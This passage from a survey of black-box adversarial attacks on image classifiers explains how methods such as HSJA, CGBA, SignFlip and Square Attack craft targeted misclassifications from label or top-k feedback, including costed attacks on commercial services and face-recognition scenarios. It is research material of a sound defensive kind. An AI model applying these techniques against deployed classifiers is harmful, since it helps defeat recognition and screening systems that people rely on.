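A separate line of research studies how to optimise a function when the only feedback is which inputs are better than others. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) proposes ZO-RankSGD for cases such as a person ranking several generated pictures. "Zeroth-order" means that the method uses no derivatives. It adds each of m random noise patterns to the current input separately and obtains a ranking of the best k results. For every pair whose order is known, it subtracts the noise pattern of the worse result from that of the better one. The average of these differences gives the direction of the next step.

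A classifier ranks labels for one image, whereas ZO-RankSGD needs a ranking of several images by one criterion. An attacker could produce such a ranking by sorting noisy copies of an image by the rank of t in each. In the earlier example, t had ranks 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 in five noisy copies. Averaging reduces these to a single number, while comparing the copies in pairs gives eight orderings and two ties, and each ordering contributes to estimating a direction. Some orderings would not match the scores of t, because t can lose a place when another class gains, even if its own score has risen.

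Tang and colleagues' results suggest that rankings can carry nearly as much information as scores. On two test functions with 100 variables, ZO-RankSGD with full rankings performed about as well as a comparable method that uses the function's values. Ranking all ten candidates also worked better than knowing only the best of 100. If this carried over to image attacks, an attacker would have good reason to use the whole list of labels rather than only the top one.

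It is uncertain whether this would carry over to attacks on classifiers. Tang and colleagues' main experiments cover only the two test functions, simulated robot control and images generated by Stable Diffusion. Their convergence guarantee weakens as the number of variables, d, grows. The bound after T steps is proportional to √(d/T), so a photograph with 268,203 pixel values would need about 2,700 times as many steps as a function with 100 variables to reach the same bound, other things being equal. The guarantee also assumes a smooth function, and although the score of t may be nearly smooth, its rank is not.

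*Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (2025) notes that rank-based methods behave the same under any rescaling of the function that preserves order. This property would suit commercial services, because it would not matter how a service converts its internal scores into confidence values. The same paper describes the theory of these methods as "far from being fully understood".

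## Later attacks that use top-k conditions

"Top-k" has two meanings in the work that followed the alternating attack of Ilyas and colleagues. It can describe the feedback, when a classifier returns scores for only its k highest-ranked classes, or the goal, when the attacker wants a chosen set of K classes to fill the top K places. For example, an attacker with K = 3 might want a photo service's top three tags for a turtle to be "conch", "speedboat" and "hippopotamus". From here on, capital K refers to the goal. The main attack built for the top-K goal needs a score for every class, so it would not work on a service that returns only a short list.

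### Square Attack with only the top score

Very few researchers have worked on limited feedback. The survey by Suya and colleagues covers 164 attacks and lists only the alternating attack under this kind of feedback. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes another for services that return a short list, but its finished image does not have to resemble an original. The only newer one seems to be by Suya and colleagues themselves. Untargeted attacks hardly need a special method, because most only have to lower the score of the original's class, which stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds.

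To find out whether a better search would help in the targeted case, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), one of the strongest methods for full-score feedback. Square Attack does not estimate gradients. It starts close to the original image, adding vertical stripes one pixel wide that change each colour by +ε or −ε. In every round it picks a square at a random position, resets each colour inside the square to +ε or −ε from the original, queries the result and keeps it if the loss has fallen. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Each query therefore tests one complete candidate, whereas NES uses 50 queries to estimate a direction before it takes a step. In untargeted tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack needed 73 queries on average when it started from stripes and 91 when it started from random noise.

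For a targeted attack, the loss is

L = −f_t + log Σ exp(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i before it converts the scores into probabilities. With this loss and an l-infinity limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 images in a test on Inception-v3. The median was 2,859 queries, about a quarter of what Ilyas and colleagues reported for NES with full scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried the margin between t and its strongest rival, but this was slower. They suspect that the strongest rival keeps changing, so that changes made against one rival undo those made against another.

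The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability of t. Although L depends on the scores of all classes, an attacker with top-k feedback can compute it from that probability alone, as long as the service returns true probabilities and t is on the list. The starting point is again the obstacle, because t is usually not on the list for the original image.

The adapted version therefore starts from a random target-class image and samples changes that gradually bring it closer to the original while t stays in the top k. The hard part was deciding when to shrink the perturbation. Suya and colleagues describe the NES attack as shrinking it only when the loss is below a fixed threshold. MindSpore's version includes this rule, but the printed algorithm does not. A fixed threshold made Square Attack even less effective, so Suya and colleagues used one that starts at 1 and halves whenever ten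 rounds in a row fail to produce a usable image with a smaller perturbation. If the loss is L as above, thresholds of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 correspond to target probabilities of 37%, 61% and 78%. After repeated failures, the attack therefore raises the classifier's confidence in t before trying to shrink the perturbation again.

Suya and colleagues tested the attacks on ImageNet with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top class and its score visible. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew. Its reported success rate was over 30%, presumably at the full 100,000 queries. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than both over most of the query range. They also report that at 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds on 20% of images, while attacks with access to every class's score succeed on nearly all of them.

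NES did surprisingly badly in the later test. It did worse than an attack that reached 30-odd per cent, although its results in the 2018 test imply a success rate of at least 46% within 50,000 queries. The classifiers and settings may have differed, and Suya and colleagues used only 100 images, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Still, the gap suggests that results for top-k attacks depend a good deal on the implementation.

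### Why an attack that ignores the score mostly won

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, designed SignFlip for label-only feedback and the l-infinity distance. It begins with a target-class image and uses a binary search to bring it closer to the original. Each later round takes two queries:

1. Add or subtract a small amount α at random at every pixel value, clip the perturbation to a limit smaller by α, and keep the result if the classifier still returns t.
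2. Pick about 0.1% of the pixel values at random, reverse the sign of the perturbation there, and again keep the result if the classifier still returns t.

Flipping signs does not change the l-infinity distance. If the perturbation is (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and the attack flips the sign of the second value, the largest change is still 0.3. The attack starts with α at 0.004, about one brightness level, and adjusts it every ten rounds. It raises α if more than 70% of recent reductions succeeded and lowers it if fewer than 30% did.

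The flips offset the effect of the reductions on the class scores. In a test on 100 ImageNet images, Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined these scores, which are not available to the attack. Every reduction that passed had lowered the score of t and raised that of the original class. Some of the flips that passed had the opposite effect. About 49% of the reductions and 24% of the flips passed.

The label is enough to select useful flips because the image is usually near the decision boundary. There, a flip that lowers the score of t is likely to cost it first place, in which case the attack discards the flip, while a flip that raises the score survives. Flips can also lead to success from many directions, because most images have many different adversarial perturbations. When the researchers generated 100 of them for each of 1,000 images, using white-box access, no two had a sign match above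 0.1 for 87.8% of the images. (The measure is 1 for identical signs and 0 for a match no better than chance.)

SignFlip also proposes 50,000 reductions in 100,000 queries, while NES with 50 queries per gradient can take only about 1,960 steps. Reading scores helps only if the resulting direction is more useful than the random moves the attacker could have tried with the same queries. Square Attack also uses few queries per move, but it was designed to search a small fixed box around the original. Large squares of extreme colour may be a poor way to turn one photograph into another, though Suya and colleagues did not test this separately.

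The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the feedback with the quality of the search. It suggests that both top-k attacks use the score badly. It cannot mean that the score is worthless, since an attacker who sees the top score also sees the label and could run SignFlip unchanged. Suya and colleagues also considered adding the score to label-only attacks, but preliminary experiments suggested this was not straightforward. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones. This is clearly right for attacks that see full scores, but not yet for those that see a single score.

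An experiment in *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a better use of the score. It compared versions of one attack on 100 ImageNet images, all starting from the same boundary points and differing only in how they weighted noisy queries when estimating a gradient. Weighting each noise pattern by the change in the score of t led to smaller perturbations than weighting it +1 or −1 according to the label. Near a boundary point, t is nearly always first or second, so a list of two classes would usually include the score this method needs, while a list of one would omit it for about half the noisy images. Reza and colleagues gave the attack all the scores, so nobody yet knows how much of the gain would remain with a short list.

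### Letting the classifier's list supply the target

The alternating attack, the adapted Square Attack and SignFlip all need a target-class image. An attacker who has none, and who does not know which labels the service uses, can still start from a blank picture. Du and colleagues call this an "input-free" attack. The finished image does not have to resemble an original, which makes the task easier but limits the attack to cases where nobody will look at the picture. Their example is an attacker who wants to unlock a face recognition system without a photograph of anyone it accepts.

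The attack starts from a uniform grey image. Many services give such an image a label like "non-object", and the list of labels they return includes no useful target.

1. Lower the score of the "non-object" label until it drops out of the top k.
2. Choose a target from the labels now on the list.
3. Raise the score of that target, shortening the step whenever a full step would push the target off the list.
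4. Stop when the score passes a chosen level.

Step 3 follows the alternating attack, except that there is no box to shrink, so the top-k condition controls only the step size. To save queries, Du and colleagues alter a region of 64 by 64 pixels and tile it across the image. The attack then searches over less than 5% as many pixels as in a full 299 by 299 image.

They tested the attack on one laboratory classifier and two commercial services, with one example each.

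| Classifier | Scores returned | Target | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Top 20 | "whistle", 5th on the list at 1.21% | 10,820 to reach first place |
| Clarifai food detection | A list that includes "apple" in 13th place | "apple" | About 5,000 to reach 90% confidence |
| Baidu animal identification | Top 5 | "purple heron" | 1,500 to remove "non-animal", then 2,400 to reach first place |

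The "apple" image cost about $6 at Clarifai's price at the time, $1.20 per 1,000 queries. The Baidu image reached first place with a score of only 0.042, and the researchers used another 3,000 queries to raise the score to 0.243. Only the Baidu attack had to push a "non-object" label off the list, since "whistle" and "apple" were already on theirs. Du and colleagues do not compare these results with attacks that start from a target-class image, because the starting conditions are too different. The attacker also has to accept a target that the service happens to list.

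In their full-score tests, the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues started from the grey image and reached all 1,000 ImageNet classes on Inception-v3 in an average of 3,948 queries, while staying within 0.05 of that image. Ilyas and colleagues had reported a median of 11,550 queries from ordinary photographs, with the same limit and classifier. Removing the distance limit lowered the average by only another 178 queries, so most of the difference probably comes from the grey image itself, which contains no object for the target to displace. Tiling and averaging successive gradients lowered the mean to 1,701.

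*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) also uses the classifier's output to choose the target class, but for an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer counts as a success. An attack that only lowers the correct class's score can waste queries when the leading wrong class keeps changing. The method therefore runs such an attack from the original image for a few rounds, then fixes the leading wrong class as the target. Tariolle and Yger tested it only with attacks that use scores, although a ranking is enough to identify the leading wrong class.

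On ResNet-50, with 100 images, an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and 10,000 rounds, committing to the leading wrong class raised the success rate of SimBA, a simple score-based attack, from 43% to 70%. Square Attack's success rate rose from 81% to 94%, but only because Tariolle and Yger had replaced its usual untargeted loss with a weaker one. The method made no difference with the usual margin loss, which already tracks the leading wrong class. It also did not help Bandits, a gradient-estimation attack, or attacks on classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples.

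When SimBA and Square Attack targeted a random wrong class, their success rates fell to 14% and 53%, both well below their rates with no target. Targeting the class that ranked second on the unaltered image worked nearly as well as the full method. Reza and colleagues found a similar spread when they attacked a classifier with 20 classes. Within 10,000 queries and an l2 limit of 4, their attack succeeded on 81% of 100 images when the target was the highest-scoring wrong class, 41% when it was random and 15% when it was the lowest-scoring. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers picked the targets, and an attacker who needs one particular class cannot choose an easier one.

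### Making chosen classes fill the top K places

GSBA-K is an attack by Reza and colleagues for the top-K goal, in which the K target classes must occupy the first K places in any order. When full scores are available, the attack starts from the original image and raises the target classes' scores until they fill those places.

When an attack has several targets, the lowest-scoring one usually limits the attack. Suppose three targets have probabilities of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10, and two noise patterns change them as follows.

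| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| With pattern A | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| With pattern B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Both patterns raise the lowest probability from 0.10 to 0.11, but A raises all three and B lowers two of them. GSBA-K gives A more weight. For each pattern z, it first checks whether the lowest target probability rose or fell. It then finds the targets whose own probabilities moved the same way, and multiplies their number by the sum of their changes:

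weight(z) = (number of such targets) × (sum of their changes in probability).

Pattern A has a weight of 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 and pattern B has a weight of 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, so A counts nine times as much. If the lowest probability fell, the weight is negative or zero, and a negative weight reverses the pattern. The sum of the weighted patterns gives the direction of the next step. With a single target, the weight is the change in its probability, much as in NES.

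Each step uses 30 noisy queries, plus one to check whether the targets have filled the top K places. Once they have, the attack finds a boundary point by binary search between the current image and the original, then reduces the perturbation from there along semicircular paths. The noise is drawn from smooth, low-frequency patterns, which make up 6.25% of all possible patterns. This restriction serves the same purpose as the tiles of Du and colleagues. With two targets and 4,000 queries, it lowered the median l2 distance from 15.82 to 9.29 compared with unrestricted noise.

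The next table gives results on ResNet-50. The boundary-point figures come from 100 test images, and the success rates from 1,000 pairs of images at an l2 limit of 4. For these 224 by 224 photographs, that limit equals changing every pixel value by about 0.01. The baseline is Square Attack, which Reza and colleagues adapted to the top-K goal.

| Target classes (K) | Median queries to first boundary point | Median l2 distance there | Success at 10,000 queries: GSBA-K / Square Attack | Success at 40,000 queries: GSBA-K / Square Attack |
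|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,803 | 9.82 | 71.6% / 35.5% | 98.6% / 79.6% |
| 2 | 2,751 | 12.12 | 45.1% / 19.1% | 92.0% / 52.4% |
| 3 | 3,896 | 13.70 | 27.3% / 9.3% | 78.8% / 31.8% |
| 4 | 4,640 | 15.24 | 15.0% / 3.1% | 63.4% / 19.7% |

With each extra target, the attack needs more queries to find a starting image, and that image is farther from the original. With four targets, the median attack uses almost half of a 10,000-query budget before it has any image that meets the goal, and that image is nearly four times as far from the original as the limit allows. The success rates at 40,000 queries show that many of these attacks only needed more queries. But with much larger target sets, success drops sharply even under a loose l2 limit of 20, from 98% of 100 images for five targets to 69% for ten and 11% for twenty.

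Reza and colleagues' attack probably does outperform Square Attack, but its lead may be overstated. Square Attack is weaker under l2 limits than under l-infinity limits. In targeted tests on Inception-v3 by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who introduced Square Attack, it failed on 33.5% of images with an l2 limit and on none with an l-infinity limit. For K above 1, Reza and colleagues also ran Square Attack with a margin loss, which compares the lowest-scoring target with the highest-scoring other class. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found a margin loss inefficient for targeted attacks. When Reza and colleagues used a similar objective to estimate gradients for their own attack, the attack often failed to find a boundary point.

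### The original against a target-class image

The GSBA-K paper also includes a rare direct comparison of two starting images. Attacks that follow the decision boundary usually find their first boundary point by binary search between the original and a target-class image. In an appendix, Reza and colleagues compare this with their own start from the original, using 100 images, ResNet-50 and a single target class. They report that their start gave a significantly smaller median perturbation, but they show the result only as curves, without numbers.

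Starting from the original image gives the better result even though it takes about 1,800 queries, compared with roughly 20 for a binary search between two photographs. The attack that begins with a target-class image therefore has about 1,780 more queries for reducing the perturbation, so the first boundary point reached from the original must be much better placed. This fits the usual practice under full-score feedback, but it doesn't help an attacker who sees only a short list of top classes.

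For K = 1, Reza and colleagues compare starting from the original image with starting from a photograph that already meets the goal. They do not report this comparison for larger K, where starting from the original takes more queries, though it would have been easy to run. They take each set of targets from the classifier's top K labels for another photograph, so that photograph could serve as the starting image. Checking it would take one query, whereas their own start needs thousands for K = 3 or 4. Their targets also tend to be related classes, such as several kinds of wading bird, and sets of unrelated classes would probably be harder to reach from either starting image.

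## Moving from a target-class image along the decision boundary

An attacker who has a target-class image and sees only labels usually starts by searching the straight line between that image and the original. Only one end of the line is in the target class t, so the line must cross the decision boundary. The attack uses a crossing as its first boundary point, then looks for other boundary points closer to the original.

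### Binary search to the boundary

Write s for the target-class image. The images on the line between it and the original x are the blends

b(α) = (1 − α)x + αs.

The blend is the original image at α = 0 and the target-class image at α = 1. At α = 0.3, each pixel value is 70% of the original's plus 30% of the target-class image's. The blend's distance from the original is α times the distance between the two images, so the attacker wants the smallest α at which the classifier still returns t.

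The attack first queries the midpoint, α = 0.5. If the classifier returns t, the search continues in the half nearer the original, and otherwise in the other half. Each query halves the remaining interval, so locating the boundary to within a fraction θ of the line takes log₂(1/θ) queries. If the photographs are 100 apart in l2 distance, ten queries locate the boundary to within about 0.1, and twenty to within about 0.0001.

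The search finds a crossing, but not necessarily the one nearest the original, because the line may leave the target class and enter it again closer to the original. A blend of a dog and a bus may also get a third label, which counts as outside the target class. For attacks that minimise the l-infinity distance, Chen and colleagues clip the image into a box around the original instead of blending, and use binary search to find the box size.

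Binary search takes few queries but leaves most of the distance to the original image. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) used about 20 queries to find a first boundary point from a random target-class image, at an l2 distance of around 85. For the paper's 224 by 224 photographs, that is a typical change of 0.22 per pixel value. The paper counts a targeted attack as successful at a distance of 12 or less, so the refinement has to remove about six-sevenths of the perturbation.

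*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) traces two techniques, binary search to a boundary and estimating the boundary's direction there, to earlier attacks on digital watermarks, in a literature that goes back to 1997.

### The Boundary Attack's random steps

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on large image classifiers. In its published form it has no binary search and approaches the boundary by its own steps. For a targeted attack, it starts from a target-class image and repeats the following:

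1. Draw random noise and scale it to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original.
2. Add the noise, then adjust the result so that its distance from the original is the same as before. This is a sideways step.
3. Query the result. If the classifier no longer returns t, discard the step.
4. Otherwise, move a fraction ε of the distance towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if the classifier still returns t.

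The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Close to a flat boundary, a random sideways step is about equally likely to land on either side. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps stay in the target class, the boundary curves noticeably at that scale, and the attack reduces δ. If about half or more stay, it raises δ. It adjusts ε similarly, based on how often the inward steps succeed. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

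Like the Boundary Attack, the alternating attack of Ilyas and colleagues keeps the image in the target class while reducing its distance to the original image. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) puts the two attacks in one category. Both combine a step that reduces the distance with a step that prepares for that reduction. The alternating attack prepares with a gradient step, while the Boundary Attack uses a sideways step to find a different image at the same distance, from which an inward step may succeed.

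The two attacks differ mainly in how they choose the move that makes room for the next step toward the original image. The alternating attack uses at least 50 queries to find a direction that should help, while the Boundary Attack tries a random one and checks the label. The Boundary Attack's steps toward the original are also proportional to the remaining distance and can grow again after failures, whereas the alternating algorithm as printed only makes its reductions in distance smaller. The Boundary Attack could also run under a top-k condition, because it works with any yes-or-no test that the starting image passes.

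With enough queries, the random steps produce very small perturbations. In targeted tests on an ImageNet classifier, Brendel and colleagues reached a median perturbation equivalent to changing each pixel value by about 0.003, less than one brightness level, compared with 0.0024 for a strong white-box attack. But in their untargeted tests, the attack took 1.2 million queries on average to converge. When Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, the Boundary Attack's median l2 distance was still 83 after 5,000 queries and 41 after 20,000.

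### HSJA's estimate of the normal direction

Chen and colleagues noted that the Boundary Attack is inefficient partly because it discards every step that leaves the target class, even though a failed step shows a direction that leads out of it. HSJA uses results from both inside and outside the target class to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary and pointing into the target class.

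Let b be a boundary point, and let φ be +1 for an image that the classifier labels t and −1 for any other. The attack draws m random directions u₁, …, uₘ of length 1, queries the image at a small distance r along each, and computes

g = 1/(m − 1) · Σ [φ(b + ruᵢ) − φ̄] uᵢ,

where φ̄ is the average of the m answers. Directions that stay in the target class count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points into the class. Subtracting φ̄ helps when b is slightly off the boundary and the answers are uneven. If 60 of 100 samples return t, then φ̄ = 0.2, so each of the 60 has a weight of 0.8 and each of the other 40 a weight of −1.2. The two groups then balance, which reduces the random error in g.

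One round of HSJA has four steps:

1. Find a boundary point by binary search.
2. Estimate the normal there with 100√n queries, where n is the number of the round.
3. Move from the boundary point along the normal by the current distance from the original divided by √n. Halve the move until the classifier returns t.
4. Use binary search between the new image and the original to find the next boundary point.

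Step 3 usually moves the image further from the original but deeper into the target class. The line back to the original then crosses the boundary at a different point, which is closer to the original if the estimated normal was roughly right.

HSJA uses most of its queries to estimate normals. With 224 by 224 photographs, the published settings allow about 16 rounds in 5,000 queries and 42 in 20,000. The binary search in each round takes about 26 queries because it has to be precise to θ = d^(−3/2), about one part in 58 million, where d is the number of pixel values. It needs this precision because the samples are so close to the boundary point. HSJA sets r to the current distance divided by d, so at a distance of 60, r is 0.0004, and a typical sample moves only a millionth of a unit towards or away from the boundary.

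In the test where the Boundary Attack reached 83 after 5,000 queries and 41 after 20,000, HSJA reached 39 and 11.

### CGBA's semicircle

CGBA estimates the normal in a similar way but uses it to define a plane that also contains the original image and the current boundary point. In this plane, it draws a semicircle whose diameter is the line from the original to the boundary point. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the boundary point is. The attack tries points successively further along the arc until one is outside the target class, then uses binary search along the arc to find where the class changes.

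A two-dimensional example shows why the semicircle works. The original is at (0, 0), and the target class is everything above the horizontal line at height 1. The nearest target-class point is (0, 1), at distance 1. The first binary search hits the boundary at (1.73, 1), at distance 2.

The semicircle runs from (1.73, 1) up through the target class and comes down across the boundary at exactly (0, 1). Lines from any point on a semicircle to the two ends of its diameter meet at a right angle. At (0, 1), one of these lines runs along the boundary, so the other, which leads to the original, is perpendicular to the boundary and is the shortest route from the original to it. This holds at any distance of the first hit, so the semicircle reaches the nearest point from any start.

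HSJA would first jump 2 units upwards, to (1.73, 3). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (0.58, 1), which is 1.15 from the original. The next table continues the calculation and adds a starting point much further away.

| Distance of the first hit | HSJA after 1, 2 and 3 rounds | Semicircle after 1 round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15, 1.05, 1.02 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.29, 1.09, 1.03 | 1 |

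Both methods soon overcome the disadvantage of the worse starting point. If the boundary were flat and the estimated normal accurate, the choice of target-class image would hardly matter.

For a photograph, the estimate of the normal is poor because it comes from only a few hundred queries in some 150,000 dimensions, so the semicircle finds the nearest boundary point in the wrong plane. In the example with the first hit at distance 2, an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is 0.5 reduces the distance to 1.58, and one with a cosine of 0.1 reduces it only to 1.98, assuming the rest of the estimate is random noise. Real attacks therefore need many rounds, and the starting distance affects how many.

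In Reza and colleagues' results for HSJA on ResNet-50, the median attack started at a distance of about 85 and needed nearly 4,000 queries to halve it. An attacker who started at half that distance could save roughly that many queries, provided that the new starting point was no worse in other ways.

### Curved and narrow target regions

The right-angle argument fails when the boundary bends between the two points where the semicircle meets it. This is likely in a targeted attack because the target class may occupy only a thin region. An untargeted attack can end in any of 999 wrong classes, which together surround the original.

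Suppose the target class is a long strip only 0.2 wide, and the line from the original image meets its edge at distance 2 and an angle of just 5°. CGBA's semicircle leaves this boundary point at right angles to the line, crosses the strip and exits on the far side. The new boundary point is still 1.99 from the original.

Reza and colleagues designed a variant, CGBA-H, for such regions. It starts with a large angle on the same semicircle and halves the angle until the classifier returns t. It then binary-searches the straight line from that point to the original. This line can run a long way inside the strip before reaching the edge. The table compares one round of each attack, starting from distance 2 with an accurate normal.

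| Target region | HSJA | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond a straight line at distance 1 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| A strip 0.2 wide, hit at 5° | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.97 |

The strip also shows how the starting image can affect the final result as well as the speed. Suppose the target class consists of two separate strips, one ending at distance 0.5 from the original and the other at 1.5. An attack that enters the second strip will usually stop at 1.5, a local minimum where every nearby image in the target class is further from the original. Small steps can't improve the result, and more queries would help only if a jump happened to land in the other strip.

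The convergence theorem for HSJA does not rule out this outcome. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, the method approaches a point where the line to the original is perpendicular to the boundary, and the end of either strip could be such a point. The theorem also requires jumps that shrink faster than 1/√n, so it narrowly excludes the algorithm's own jumps, which shrink as 1/√n. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted attack "may be trapped in a bad local minimum" because it starts from an arbitrary target-class image.

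### How curved the boundaries are

Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary around five images under untargeted attack and five pairs of images under targeted attack, using 400 queries to estimate each normal vector. The untargeted boundaries were nearly flat, while the targeted ones were strongly curved, with narrow target regions. This evidence is limited because there are only ten plots, and each shows a single plane through a space of 150,528 dimensions.

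The attacks' performance is better evidence. The table gives median l2 distances on ResNet-50, measured over 1,000 images for untargeted attacks and 1,000 pairs for targeted ones.

| Attack | Untargeted, after 1,000 / 5,000 / 20,000 queries | Targeted, after 1,000 / 5,000 / 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 13.42 / 3.76 / 1.79 | 64.27 / 34.58 / 7.99 |
| CGBA | 6.03 / 1.44 / 0.59 | 78.99 / 41.71 / 5.38 |
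| CGBA-H | 5.78 / 1.51 / 0.62 | 56.01 / 21.83 / 4.03 |

After 1,000 queries in the targeted test, the attacks rank in the same order as in the strip example, and CGBA's image is barely closer to the original than at the start. CGBA later overtakes HSJA, and Reza and colleagues attribute this to the boundary looking flatter as the image approaches the original. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and probably a wider region for each, CGBA finishes slightly ahead of CGBA-H.

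CGBA and CGBA-H can be compared most directly, because both use the same noise. They beat HSJA on ImageNet partly because they used only smooth, low-frequency noise, while HSJA had no such restriction. On CIFAR-10 all three attacks searched the full space, and after 20,000 queries against one classifier, the median was 0.251 for CGBA-H and 0.252 for HSJA.

Ma and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about curvature. Their Tangent Attack replaces HSJA's jump along the normal with a jump to the point where a line from the original just touches a sphere around the boundary point. In the flat example, a jump of length 1 from a boundary point at distance 2 from the original leads to a new boundary point at distance 1.15 with the tangent and 1.32 with the normal. The flat version did better in targeted attacks than a version they built for curved boundaries. They infer that target regions are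 narrower and more scattered, but have locally smoother boundaries.

This is weak evidence for flatness, since the two versions had nearly the same mean distance after 5,000 queries on ResNet-101 (27.7 and 27.9). The two findings may also concern different scales, because a boundary can be nearly flat within one jump and still bend sharply over the 85 units between a first boundary point and the original.

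### Results from different starting images

Brendel and colleagues ran the untargeted Boundary Attack, which starts from random noise, ten times on the same image. The runs ended in two minima at similar distances from the original, and the researchers cite this as evidence that the starting point makes little difference. The result shows that an attack can have more than one end point, but it is weak evidence about targeted attacks, where one end point may be much worse than another.

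In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) tested the targeted case, first on a two-dimensional example with a curved boundary. They ran three attacks 100,000 times each from the same starting point. HSJA found the nearest target-class point in 2.5% of runs. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction from the original in which the boundary is closest, never found it. All three could find it from other starting points. The example shows that the starting point can determine the result, but it doesn't show how often this happens with photographs.

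Vo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using each of the nine wrong classes as the target. They called a pair of original and starting images "hard" for an attack if its adversarial image was still at an l2 distance of 0.9 or more from the original after 50,000 queries. In one hard case, where the original image was a car and the target class was "dog", HSJA and Sign-OPT made no further progress even with 100,000 queries.

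They then took 100 hard pairs for the Boundary Attack and 100 for HSJA and Sign-OPT, and replaced each starting image with ten random images of the target class. The final distance varied considerably with the starting image for all three attacks. In an example with a car and two dog pictures, the Boundary Attack did better starting from one dog picture, and HSJA and Sign-OPT from the other, so a good starting image for one attack may be poor for another.

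These pairs exaggerate the problem because Vo and colleagues selected them for being difficult. On easy pairs, the attacks did about equally well. More convincing evidence comes from a balanced sample of classes, where the older attacks' results again varied noticeably with the starting image. The paper shows this variation only as circles of different sizes, without numbers. It also reports no repeated runs from the same image, so some of the variation may come from randomness in the attacks.

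RamBoAttack is designed to escape local minima. It runs HSJA or Sign-OPT until progress stalls, then moves small square blocks of pixels towards their values in the original image, keeping each change if the classifier still returns t. It finishes with Sign-OPT. The block stage doesn't require estimating the boundary's normal, and it can remove parts of the starting image that the classifier does not need to return t. The remaining perturbation tends to lie on the features that matter most for the target class. Edge-based starting images are meant to preserve these features.

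On the full CIFAR-10 test set, RamBoAttack had about a tenth as many hard pairs as HSJA or Sign-OPT at distance limits from 0.9 to 1.1. The next table gives l2 distances after 50,000 queries on the balanced samples of 900 CIFAR-10 pairs and 1,000 ImageNet pairs. It shows the version of RamBoAttack that begins with HSJA.

| Dataset | HSJA, mean / median | RamBoAttack, mean / median |
|---|---|---|
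| CIFAR-10 | 0.460 / 0.273 | 0.300 / 0.260 |
| ImageNet | 7.09 / 4.87 | 4.80 / 3.92 |

On CIFAR-10, the block stage lowers the mean by a third but the median by only 5%. Most attacks therefore end about equally well either way, but a minority get badly stuck without it. Most papers on label-only attacks report medians, which largely hide that minority.

An attacker whose search reaches a bad local minimum could also restart from another target-class image, but each full attempt takes thousands of queries. CGBA instead compares several images before refinement begins. Vo and colleagues knew of no method for identifying a good starting image before an attack.

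## Choosing and testing target-class images

An attacker can learn how good a starting image is only by running the attack from it, but quicker checks can rule out some bad ones. Few attacks use such checks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that most attacks focus on refinement and largely overlook the starting point.

The simplest rule is to pick a random target-class image. An attacker who has several could instead pick the one with the smallest l2 distance from the original, which requires no queries. The attacker could also pick the image whose line to the original crosses the decision boundary closest to the original. Finding the crossings takes queries, but refinement starts from the crossing.

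Suppose image A is at a distance of 100 from the original, and the line from the original to A crosses the boundary at a distance of 90. Image B is 130 away, but its line crosses the boundary at 78. B gives the better boundary point because that point is closer to the original, even though B itself is farther away than A.

This could happen often, because two pictures can have a small l2 distance between them without looking alike. A pale, low-contrast photograph is fairly close to almost any original, since its pixel values are all near the middle of the range. Its object is also faint, so blending in a little of the original may be enough to change the label.

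### Pixel distance and the final perturbation

Liu and colleagues tested whether a target-class image closer to the original leads to a smaller perturbation. They ran their attack, qFool, on a photograph of a school bus with three target classes and three random images of each, using about 100,000 queries per run. Each cell below gives the distance between the target-class image and the original, followed by the final perturbation in units of 0.0001.

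| Target class | Closest image | Middle image | Farthest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| French loaf | 0.159 → 5.3 | 0.180 → 7.9 | 0.182 → 5.8 |
| Golden retriever | 0.122 → 3.1 | 0.192 → 7.1 | 0.211 → 3.1 |
| Sunflower | 0.126 → 7.1 | 0.155 → 8.9 | 0.200 → 3.6 |

The final perturbations are mean squared errors, although the caption calls them l2 distances. The label does not affect their order.

The closest image worked best for the French loaf and tied with the farthest for the golden retriever. For the sunflower, its final error was twice that of the farthest image. Over all nine runs, the correlation between starting distance and final perturbation is −0.18. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two are not positively correlated, and suggest that images with similar pixel values may differ in the features the classifier uses.

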